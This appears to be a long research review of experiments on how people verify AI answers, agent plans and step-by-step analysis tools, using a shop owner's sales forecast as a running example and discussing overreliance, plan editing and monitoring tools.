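Contradictions in an explanation can help people notice that an answer is wrong. Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put about half of South Americans in Brazil. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. People reached the right answer in 30% of those cases, compared with 17% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. About 70% still accepted the wrong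 answer despite the contradiction.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong and links were available, people who opened at least one were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and may have done better anyway. Kim and colleagues also found that links made people more confident in their answers, and several participants said an answer was more credible simply because it had sources.

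### The whole document, an excerpt or an AI's opinion

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of unopened links by analysing only people who had looked at the supporting material. The 162 participants, all members of the US public, checked details that an AI had taken from three news articles about endangered animals. They checked five details per article, such as a study's location and main finding, and on average 30% were wrong.

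One group could open the whole article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the AI's answer in a keyword search. The third saw an explanation by an AI and couldn't see the article. Overall accuracy was similar, at 86%, 83% and 81%, and the differences could be due to chance, but the groups made different kinds of mistakes.

The researchers report how many answers people judged correctly and how many they accepted. With 30% of the answers wrong, those two figures are enough to estimate the share of wrong answers that people caught:

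share caught = (accuracy − acceptance + 30%) ÷ 60%

For the group with AI explanations, that is (80.8 − 86.5 + 30) ÷ 60, or about 40%. The same calculation gives 74% for the whole article and 81% for the excerpts. For every 100 answers, of which 30 are wrong, the results would look like this:

| | Whole article | Three excerpts | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
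| Right answers rejected, out of 70 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| Average time for a correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

People who saw the AI explanation rarely rejected any answer, so they rejected few right ones but missed most of the errors. They were as confident as the other groups. People who saw the excerpts took less time than those who saw the whole article and caught about as many errors, but they rejected more right answers, perhaps because the three excerpts didn't always include the paragraph they needed.

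The comparison was somewhat unfair to AI explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. Although the model sometimes pointed out that the answer was wrong anyway, participants mostly got a defense of the answer instead of the independent check they expected. An AI that looked for faults might have helped more. But a model that explains its own answer is usually closer to defending it than checking it, so the result is still relevant to the explanations people normally get.

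The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than people with the AI explanation. They also did slightly better than people with excerpts, although that difference could be due to chance. An answer that draws on several parts of a document is harder to check against a few paragraphs, and people are also most likely to ask an AI for this kind of answer.

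### What to check a step against

The experiments with Wikipedia claims and news articles suggest that access to the source matters more than how finely an answer is split, though the tasks and models were different. He and colleagues tested whether splitting helps people who already have the source. People who judged sub-facts against Wikipedia passages gained nothing overall, but the group that saw no steps had the passages too, so the experiment couldn't show whether the passages themselves helped. Irons and colleagues tested what happens when people have an AI's account in place of the source. People who checked details against a news article caught far more errors than those who had only an AI's explanation.

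Showing people the model's account alongside the source may make them less accurate when the AI is wrong. In those cases, participants in the study by He and colleagues were right 34% of the time with the passages alone and 24% when they also saw the AI's steps. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues were right 32% of the time with links alone and 23% with links and an explanation. Neither experiment was designed to test this comparison, but the drops are similar.

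The model's account is still useful for finding where to look. If the agent reports that it dropped 1,800 rows because they were duplicates, the owner knows which rows to open, but she shouldn't count the explanation as evidence that they are duplicates. She can also compare the account with her request, as the marketing staff did when they saw that the AI had tested only one price. Ideally, she looks at the rows before reading the agent's reasons, since the reasons could make her more willing to accept a mistake.

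No document supports some steps, such as the 10% growth rate, which the owner can check only against what she knows about the rival shop. A tool could mark such steps as assumptions instead of attaching a source that doesn't support them.

To find a missing step, the owner would have to start from her own records and check the forecast against them. She could go through last year's sales week by week and ask whether the forecast accounts for each unusually busy week. She would then find the week before Easter, even though the agent never mentioned it. None of these experiments asked people to check an answer this way.

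## Experiments on reviewing a plan before the work is done

Most of the checks in these experiments came after the AI had finished. The owner could instead read the agent's execution plan before it starts. For her forecast, the plan might be:

1. Load the sales records and add them up by month.
2. Estimate yearly growth from last year's sales.
3. Apply that growth to the first six months of 2026.
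4. Draw a chart and write a short explanation.

She can read this in a minute without seeing any code. If step 2 reminds her of the rival shop, she can correct it in one sentence, before the agent does work it would have to redo.

But the plan looks sensible even though it leaves out Easter. The agent also wrote the plan, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) point out that people may accept a plausible plan as uncritically as any other AI output.

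### Trusting flawed plans as often as sound ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an agent's plan, its actions or both. The 248 participants were online workers, most with some experience of language models. An agent running on GPT-3.5 did six everyday tasks in a simulation, so no real money moved. For each task it wrote a plan, then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm.

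The four groups had 60 to 64 people each. The first could change nothing. The second could add, delete, reword or split the steps of the plan. The third could approve each action as it came up, give feedback on it or choose a different one. The fourth could do everything the second and third could.

Three of the plans had flaws. The currency plan put two trades into one step, so the agent made only one of them. The credit card plan left out looking up the full card number, and the television repair plan ended with a step that matched none of the agent's available actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended with a correct result:

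| Task | Plan | No involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy euros and sell dollars | Flawed | 0 | 10 | 0 | 13 |
| Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75 |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44 | 36 | 42 | 52 |
| Set and change alarms | Sound | 95 | 75 | 89 | 82 |
| Book return flights | Sound | 98 | 92 | 91 | 90 |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6 | 3 | 23 | 22 |
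| Average | | 54 | 47 | 53 | 56 |

The differences in the bottom row could be due to chance. Editing the plan clearly improved the results only for the currency trades, and even there only about 12% of the people who could edit it completed both trades. They had been told in a tutorial that each step could hold only one action.

Editing also lowered the quality of all three plans that had nothing wrong with them, and for the alarms it cut the success rate from 92% to about 78%. This is underreliance, because people changed plans that were already sound.

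The trip to Japan failed for a different reason. The plan was sound, but while carrying it out the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could catch this only by watching the agent's actions. Those who could step in at that stage raised the success rate from about 5% to 23%.

The researchers also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, people trusted the three sound plans and the three flawed ones equally often, 87% of the time, so their trust didn't indicate whether a plan was sound.

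That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. The agent paid the credit card debt correctly in 78% of the runs without human involvement, so trusting that plan was reasonable. Even someone who judged every plan perfectly would often have been wrong about the result, because the agent failed in 235 of the 717 cases (33%) where it had a top-rated plan. It nearly always failed because it filled in a wrong detail or couldn't produce a usable action.

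GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models, so these failure rates are out of date, but people may still be as ready to trust a plausible plan. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, saw a similar tendency when people reviewed the finished work of a newer web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had been reasonable. They found the fewest errors when using a flowchart, which emphasized the process more than the other two experimental displays did.

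In the plan-then-execute study, letting people edit plans made them less confident in the plans, and letting them change actions made them less confident in the execution. But they were no better at telling which results were right. In all four groups, people's trust matched the actual result about 65% of the time.

One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine", and would have preferred to see a trial run and then go back to the plan. The system didn't allow that, so someone who noticed during execution that a trade was missing couldn't add a step for it. This is one reason to put checkpoints later in the task as well as at the start.

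### Making people think before they accept

If people approve plans too easily, a designer can add a cognitive forcing function, a feature that makes them stop and think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name another possible diagnosis before settling on one. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which such features reduced overreliance on AI, though people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

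The evidence since then is mixed. According to the review of earlier work in *AI Watchdog* (2026), forcing functions reduce overreliance more reliably than explanations do when people make a single decision. But three forcing functions failed in an experiment where 373 people used AI recommendations to judge the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. They were especially ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

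Those studies dealt with single recommendations. Ghosh and colleagues tried forcing functions on plans, in an experiment with 214 online workers from the United Kingdom and the United States in July and August 2025. GPT-4o had written a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks, and the researchers had it plant an error in three of the plans:

| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Library notice (a warm-up) | None |
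| Report on user reviews of an app | A wrong step: emphasise the praise, although many reviews were complaints |
| Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | A missing step: list the follow-up actions, which the request had asked for |
| Summary of new research on Anne Frank's death, for museum executives | Needless steps: sort the article into themes and stress her resilience and her diary |

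The drafts followed the plans, errors included. People read both and rated how ready they were to use. Three of the four groups then had to answer questions about the plan:

- The assumptions group (45 people) picked at least one step and said what the AI was taking for granted there. They could choose from two suggestions or write their own.
- The what-if group (50) picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
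- A third group (59) answered both kinds of question.
- The remaining 60 people just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and could earn a bonus for good feedback. The researchers counted it as overreliance if someone accepted a faulty plan or draft without identifying the planted error.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The gap between them, estimated from the statistical test, was roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless the rates were very high or very low. No other difference in overreliance was clear, including the one between the assumptions group and the group that answered no questions. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that asking about assumptions leads to less overreliance than asking "what if", but much weaker evidence that it leads to less overreliance than asking nothing.

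The assumption questions didn't seem to make people reject good work. People who were asked these questions rejected sound drafts least often, and people who were asked no questions did so most often, though these differences could be due to chance.

One plausible reason for the gap is that people can answer a what-if question about how much a step matters without checking whether the step is right. The owner could answer that her forecast would be useless if the growth estimate were wrong, and still accept growth of 10%. She is more likely to think of the rival shop if she has to state the assumptions behind that estimate.

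### Doubts about the result

A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusted for the task and for differences between people, seems to contradict the first. The adjusted accuracy was 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group with both kinds of question, 52% for the group with no questions and 58% for the what-if group. This order is the exact reverse of the one in the raw results, yet the researchers describe the two analyses as consistent.

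The second analysis probably predicted wrong answers but labelled them as right ones. A swapped label would explain why it shows people doing better on the faulty tasks, when the raw results show them doing worse. It would also mean that the adjusted figures favour the assumption questions too. But the two tests that compare the group given these questions with the group given none also disagree with each other, so the second analysis adds little support until someone corrects it.

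The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. GPT-4o had written separate suggestions for each step, and some nearly gave away the planted error. For the council summary, one suggested assumption was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness", which mentions what the plan had left out. The what-if questions used the same general wording for every task and contained no such hints. People chose which steps to look at, so not everyone in the assumptions group saw the hints, but the comparison is still partly between questions with hints and questions without them. In ordinary use, a model that left the follow-up actions out of its plan would probably leave them out of its questions too.

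The researchers also report that people found the what-if questions more helpful than the assumption questions, even though they worked less well. The ratings don't clearly show this, because the difference could be due to chance. In separate interviews with 12 people who tried both, six liked the assumption questions most and four preferred the what-if questions. People who answered both kinds rated the questions as more helpful than either other group did but didn't catch clearly more errors, which is clearer evidence of a mismatch between how helpful questions seem and how well they work.

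Overall mental effort was similar in all four groups, but the assumption questions were less demanding than the combination, which makes them preferable if the two perform equally well.

The questions were about plans, but people could already see the draft on the screen. Only four of the 12 interviewees read the plan first. Five started with the draft, and three used the plan only for reference. The questions prompted people to go back to steps they had skipped and to the source material. One person realised that a step relied on information the source didn't contain. The experiment can't show whether people would have found the same errors from the plan alone, as the owner would have to if she reviewed it before the agent began.

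### Building the plan from small choices

The website-planning system that Zhou and colleagues built takes another approach. The user doesn't review a finished plan, but helps to write one by working through the tree of small decisions. Its five fixed branches are product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience. The system goes through them as follows:

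1. It asks the next unsettled question at the end of a branch, finishing one branch before it starts another.
2. The model summarises the user's answer and adds it to a running record of what the user wants.
3. The model revises the rest of the tree to fit that record, so earlier answers shape later questions.
4. When nothing is left to settle, the model writes a requirements document from the tree and the record.

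For the owner's forecast, one branch might cover unusual weeks and include a question about whether any of her busy periods fall on different dates each year. She would think of Easter at once, but only if the model included that question.

To measure how well this works, the researchers needed users whose wishes they already knew. They took real websites, had models write a requirements document for each, and treated that document as what the user secretly wanted. They then broke it into individual requirements and scored the new document against them:

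alignment score = requirements met ÷ all requirements on the list

In one example, a person asked for a tool to monitor how fast a website loads around the world. The user experience part of the list had nine requirements. The new document fully met four, earned half credit for three and missed two, for a score of 5.5 out of 9, or 61%. It left out a way for other programs to connect to the tool and a version that users control with typed commands.

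In that example, the user also handed decisions back to the model by answering "recommended" to two of the three questions shown, including the one about what should count as "slow". Those parts of the document record the model's choices, made with the user's permission.

The main test covered 37 websites. These are the alignment scores as percentages:

| Model writing the document | No questions | Free-form chat | Tree of choices |
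|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7 | 56.5 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4 | 35.9 | 55.4 |

Zhou and colleagues emphasise that Gemini's score rose by 54%, from 0.359 with free-form chat to 0.554 with the tree. But free-form chat had made Gemini's documents worse than asking nothing, and the tree scored only nine percentage points higher than asking nothing.

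Some of the chat scores may also be too low. The researchers list a score for each of the five branches, and the plain average of these nearly matches the overall score wherever the model asked no questions, but not for free-form chat. Using the plain averages, the tree would still beat chat with all three models, but its lead would be about ten points with GPT-5 and 13 with Gemini, instead of 17 and 20.

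### Who was making the choices

DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users in that table, answering from the hidden document. The researchers compared its answers with those of people who had the same information. The people agreed with one another 72% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 matched 68% of the answers they agreed on.

A simulated user also has an advantage over a real one, because its preferences are complete and already written down. Until someone asks, the owner may not know whether she would rather run out of chocolates or have some left over, and she may change her mind when she sees what each choice costs.

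In the test with a real user, one hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and GPT-5 wrote the documents. The score rose as the person answered more questions, and they said the system gave them detailed control. This shows that a person can use the system, but with one participant and no reported comparison with ordinary chat, it doesn't show how much the system would help people in general.

Zhou and colleagues warn that the running record could amplify an early misunderstanding. Suppose the owner says at the start that she hates running out of stock, and the model takes this to mean she wants a generous forecast. Later questions about growth and holidays might then offer only generous options. The forecast would be too high even though she chose sensibly from the options each time.

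The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user answered "don't care". With this penalty alone, the score rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%. The approach could also teach a model to avoid questions that matter but bore people. The owner might well say that she doesn't care about date formats, even though she lost the market stall sales because of them.

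### Stating a wish and catching a mistake

A plan can help the owner in two ways. It can prompt her to add something she hadn't mentioned, such as that the date of Easter changes each year. It can also help her notice that the agent has misunderstood or forgotten something she did mention. Both improve the forecast, but only the second involves catching an error by the AI.

Zhou and colleagues measured only how well the document reflected people's wishes. Ghosh and colleagues gave participants fixed requests, leaving them no wishes of their own to add, and measured whether they spotted the fault. The study by He and colleagues also supplied complete requests, so participants mainly had to catch and repair mistakes, and most failed to do so where it was most needed.

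The distinction matters when choosing a tool. If a company reports that customers get better results when they can edit the plan, the customers may just be adding details they left out at first. That is useful, but it doesn't mean they would notice if the agent subtracted refunds twice.

However, stating wishes clearly can make some mistakes easier to catch. The request for the council summary listed decisions, discussions and action items. Someone who checked the plan against this list would have found that action items were missing, even without knowing anything about councils. A written request lets a reviewer find some gaps by comparing two lists, which is easier than noticing them unaided, but the comparison can't reveal what the request itself left out.

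Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions next to its finished work, and tested it with 12 people. The participants found errors faster than with the ordinary display, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Across the group's studies, people also changed their minds about what counted as a correct answer while the agent was working, so requirements listed during planning may no longer match what they want by the end.

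## Trials of tools that stop for the user at each step

Some faults, such as the 1,800 dropped rows, appear only once the agent's code runs. Several tools therefore show the work in stages and let the user change one stage before the next begins. People who try these tools usually like them. Only some of the trials counted errors, and in those the gains were smaller or less certain than the users' ratings suggest.

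### One question, split in two ways

After their study of 15 analysts, Kazemitabaar and colleagues built two tools that let users edit the AI's assumptions. One of their test tasks was to find the five highest-rated Nivea products in a product file. The task was easy to get wrong because Nivea has several sub-brands and the ratings column needs cleaning before a program can read it as numbers.

One tool, Stepwise, splits the task into successive subgoals. With invented details, it might go like this:

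1. The tool loads the file.
2. It proposes a subgoal, finding the Nivea products, and lists its assumptions with the action that follows from each. It might assume that every Nivea product has exactly "Nivea" in the brand column, and so plan to keep only those rows.
3. The user edits the assumptions, and the tool writes and runs code for that subgoal alone.
4. The user looks at the resulting table. If Nivea Men is missing, they can notice it here, before the tool has ranked anything.
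5. The tool proposes the next subgoal, cleaning the ratings, and continues in this way until the task is finished.

The other tool, Phasewise, covers the whole task in three phases. It first shows the columns it selects as relevant, its assumptions about each, and statistics such as how often each value occurs. For example, a list of brands would show Nivea Men next to Nivea. It then presents an execution plan, including optional steps that the user can tick. Finally, it writes and runs all the code.

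Stepwise lets users see results along the way, but it doesn't show what comes next, and four participants disliked this. It also makes omissions harder to spot, because users can't check the full list of steps for gaps. Phasewise shows the whole plan, but the user has to approve it before seeing any results. Participants also felt more overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise than in an ordinary chat.

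### How many faults people missed

Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested both tools against a chat version on 18 people who were proficient in Python and regularly analysed data. Each person did two tasks on each of the three systems, which all ran on GPT-4 Turbo. The chat version also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them. The researchers made the data messier to create six hard tasks, each with two known faults. They then ran each task ten times on every system to confirm that the AI always failed without human help.

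Participants said when they thought they had a correct result. If a fault remained, the experimenter pointed it out and they continued. With up to two of these hints per task, they succeeded in 101 of 108 attempts (94%). This rate doesn't measure how well people check AI output, because an attempt counted as a success even if the experimenter had pointed out a fault.

The hints themselves are more informative, because each one marks a moment when someone accepted a faulty result:

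| | Chat | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Hints after someone wrongly thought they had finished | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Attempts never completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Successes without a hint (estimated) | 22–23 | 24–28 | 24–26 |
| Average time for completed tasks | 9 minutes | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

The estimates are based on the assumption that no attempt needed more than one hint. They are ranges because some unfinished attempts may also have involved a hint.

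The differences in hints and time could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. If Stepwise really reduces the share of attempts that need a hint from 36% to 22%, as in the table, an experiment would need about 160 independent attempts with each tool to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction.

The differences in how people felt were clearer. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and found it easier to verify the work and to step in when something went wrong, but they didn't feel more successful. The researchers say future work should measure how much control people actually have.

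With all three systems, people checked the work mainly by reading code and opening the intermediate tables. The owner would be able to check only the tables, if there were any. Sometimes the code went straight to the final answer or overwrote its earlier tables, and one participant concluded that they would just have to trust it. Others told the tool to produce something they could check, such as a few sample groups. The owner could similarly ask for a table of monthly totals before the agent estimates growth.

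People were also reluctant to correct an early step, because doing so erased any changes they had made to later ones. This design discourages people from fixing mistakes they notice late.

### Where a spreadsheet agent should stop

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues tested a similar idea in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), using an agent that edits Excel files directly. Their tool, PISTA, stops whenever the agent changes data or formulas or makes a decision that affects later steps, and it bundles smaller operations into those steps. For the owner, it would stop when the agent dropped rows or chose a growth rate, but not each time the agent opened a sheet. Unlike the schedule that Zhou and colleagues tested on 48 people, this rule doesn't require an estimate of how reliable each step is.

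Eight people tried an early version that highlighted every cell the agent had changed. Several said this didn't help them check the work, because it didn't show how the agent had calculated the new values. PISTA therefore shows the formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. If one formula fills 500 cells, the user only has to check it once. Users can also ask about a step, correct it, or create a second version of the work from that point and compare the two.

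In the main trial, 12 graduate students and four people who worked in financial analytics each did one financial task with PISTA and another with the same agent without these features. The agent ran on Gemini 3.0 Flash. On average, people met 53% of a task's requirements with PISTA and 50% without it. Sessions with PISTA averaged 2.12 detected issues and sessions without it averaged 1.75, or about 34 and 28 in total. The researchers don't report a significance test for that difference, and their count includes issues that the tool raised by itself. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how many issues there were to find.

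The researchers conclude that people using PISTA caught errors they would have missed in a review at the end, but the evidence for this is mostly what participants said. The evidence that PISTA helped people understand the work is better. When asked to explain what the agent had done, participants made an average of 4.38 relevant points with PISTA and 2.94 without it.

People also said they trusted PISTA more. One "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking its work. The researchers see this trust as justified because people had followed each step. But nearly half of the requirements were still unmet at the end, so people had little reason to check less thoroughly.

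### Formulas taken apart into columns

In *COLDECO*, Ferdowsi, Williams and colleagues (2023) ran a fairer test of error detection, because half of the results participants had to judge were correct. ColDeco is an Excel tool that splits an AI-written formula into helper columns, each showing one part of the calculation. In one example, a formula builds people's initials from their first, middle and last names but returns a blank for anyone without a middle name. The helper columns show each initial separately, so the user can see where the calculation fails without reading any code.

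ColDeco also groups rows that the formula treats the same way and shows one example from each group. Here, nine rows have initials and two are blank. For the owner, this could put the market stall's sales in their own group, because the formula fails to read their dates. She wouldn't have to suspect a problem with the dates beforehand.

The trial involved 24 spreadsheet users in 12 professions, but 18 of them were at least moderately experienced programmers. Each user had up to seven minutes to judge each of four results produced with OpenAI's Codex model. They had the row groups and a description of the formula in words for all four results, but helper columns for only two.

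People accepted 43 of 48 sound results but correctly diagnosed only 20 of 48 faulty ones. They misjudged another 12 and ran out of time on the remaining 16. The faulty formulas were also more complicated, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that people accept formulas by default.

Helper columns didn't clearly improve these results. On one faulty formula, only two of 12 people were right with helper columns, compared with seven of 12 without them. The difference could be due to chance, but a plausible reason is that people with helper columns had to expand the formula four times to reach the values they needed, because it was a chain of conditions with the mistake in the last one. They were also less confident about this answer than the people without helper columns, so they may have sensed that they were struggling. Even so, people rated helper columns 4.5 out of 5 on average for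 usefulness in inspecting values.

### Control that people like but seldom use

The participants in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) were probably more like the shop owner. The 24 participants worked in fields such as healthcare, finance and retail, used spreadsheets more than once a week and knew how to use formulas. In February 2026, each used an Excel agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for two open-ended tasks, such as making a household budget and a personal schedule. For one task, the agent started work immediately. For the other, it first asked questions and proposed a plan of at most seven steps. Users could edit the plan, or run only the first few steps and look at the result before continuing.

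People answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions. When they had the plan, only 14% of their requirements came up after they saw the agent's changes to the spreadsheet, compared with 41% when they didn't. But only six of the 24 people stopped partway to look at the work, and only two edited the plan directly, although 14 praised the ability to edit it.

People preferred the version with the plan, but the finished spreadsheets were similar. There was no right answer to score, so the trial didn't measure errors. People made fewer late changes with the plan, and the researchers take this as a sign that the spreadsheets matched people's goals better. People may also have looked less critically at a spreadsheet built from a plan they had already accepted.

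Cocoa, a tool by Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), lets users divide the steps of a task between themselves and an agent, and edit the agent's results before it continues. In a laboratory trial, 16 researchers used it to plan research and search the literature. They found it easier to steer than a chat tool (a median rating of 4 out of 5 against 3), but rated both tools 3.5 for usefulness. With Cocoa, they spent 34% of their time inspecting results and 15% changing them, compared with 54% and 3% with chat. This suggests that they were more actively involved with Cocoa, but it doesn't show whether they caught more errors.

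Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, and kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory. These steps often depended on their own judgement, such as developing an argument or deciding what was new about an idea. The owner could likewise let the agent add up her sales but set the growth rate herself. She would then have one less AI assumption to check, although her estimate could be wrong too.

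A tool can also stop only for actions that are hard to undo. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system in which developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The agent needs the user's approval to upload a file, but not to scroll down a page. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, the system uses a model to determine whether approval is needed. This kind of rule could stop the agent from sending an order to the owner's chocolate supplier without her approval. It probably wouldn't stop the agent from leaving 1,800 rows out of a calculation, because she could run the calculation again. The rule limits the damage from unnoticed errors without helping her notice them.

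### Tools that suggest what to check

Newer tools also help users decide what to check. In *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a second AI system monitors an agent that analyses data. The second system summarises each stage at five levels of detail, warns about suspicious steps and suggests ways to check results. The paper's example is a sales manager who has little programming experience and wants to forecast demand. MUSE warns him that the agent has deleted the early sales records for each product, explains why those records might still be useful, and offers three ways to revise the step.

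They tested MUSE on 15 people from fields including finance, physics and education. Five used MUSE, five saw the agent's raw records, and five used a simpler tool with summaries and the same method of detecting problems, but no built-in way to fix them. Each person did two tasks with an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers inspected the finished analyses, and any mistake in preparing the data or in choosing, training or testing the model counted as a failure:

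| | Raw records | Simpler summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful analyses, out of 10 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average time per task | 26 minutes | 19 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Warnings shown in total | None | 39 | 36 |
| Warnings fixed per person | – | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The rise from five successes to nine is encouraging, though with so few people it could be chance. MUSE did no better than the simpler tool, even though its users fixed more than three times as many warnings. Some of those warnings may not have mattered to the final result, or the test may have been too easy to show a benefit, since only one analysis failed in each of the two groups. MUSE users were nevertheless the most confident in their results.

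More than half of the warnings were about data assumptions that the agent hadn't checked. People made only two revision requests in response to warnings that required them to interpret the data or know the subject, compared with seven for warnings about how the agent had tested its models, which had a clearer remedy. The owner might act more often on the first kind, because she knows what her own data mean but not how to test a model.

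If neither AI system accounts for Easter, though, the owner will get no warning about it and may take that as a sign that the forecast is sound.

*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a display for long analyses in which an agent pursues several questions at once. A timeline shows each line of inquiry, what it found and which columns of data it used, and the user can pause or end one line without stopping the others. The user could see that the agent never used the refunds column, for example, but not that it ignored Easter, which has no column. Twelve students gave AdaLens an average usability score of 87 out of 100. The researchers didn't compare it with another tool or measure how many errors the students caught.

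### When confidence rises but accuracy doesn't

Greater confidence can weaken oversight even if people miss no more errors than before, because they may ask for fewer second checks. Suppose 20 of every 100 forecasts are still faulty after the owner has checked them. She sends the 50 she feels unsure about to her accountant, who catches every error in them. If her doubts are unrelated to which forecasts are faulty, the accountant will catch ten errors and the other ten will affect her orders.

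Now suppose a new tool leaves the same 20 faulty forecasts but makes her feel unsure about only 20 of the 100. The accountant will catch four errors, and the other 16 will affect her orders. She is as good at checking as before, but she asks for help less often.

Extra confidence could help a user who used to reject many sound forecasts by reducing that underreliance. Feeling in control may also encourage people to look more closely. One analyst who tried Stepwise and Phasewise said they tended to accept assumptions they couldn't change but were more critical of the ones they could edit.

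An overall trust rating can't show whether people are more confident in sound results than in faulty ones, which is what matters. Researchers would need to record people's confidence in each result and compare it with whether that result was correct, including cases where the AI made no mistake. Without that comparison, a company might pick the tool its staff trust most, and so prefer MUSE to a simpler tool that did equally well.
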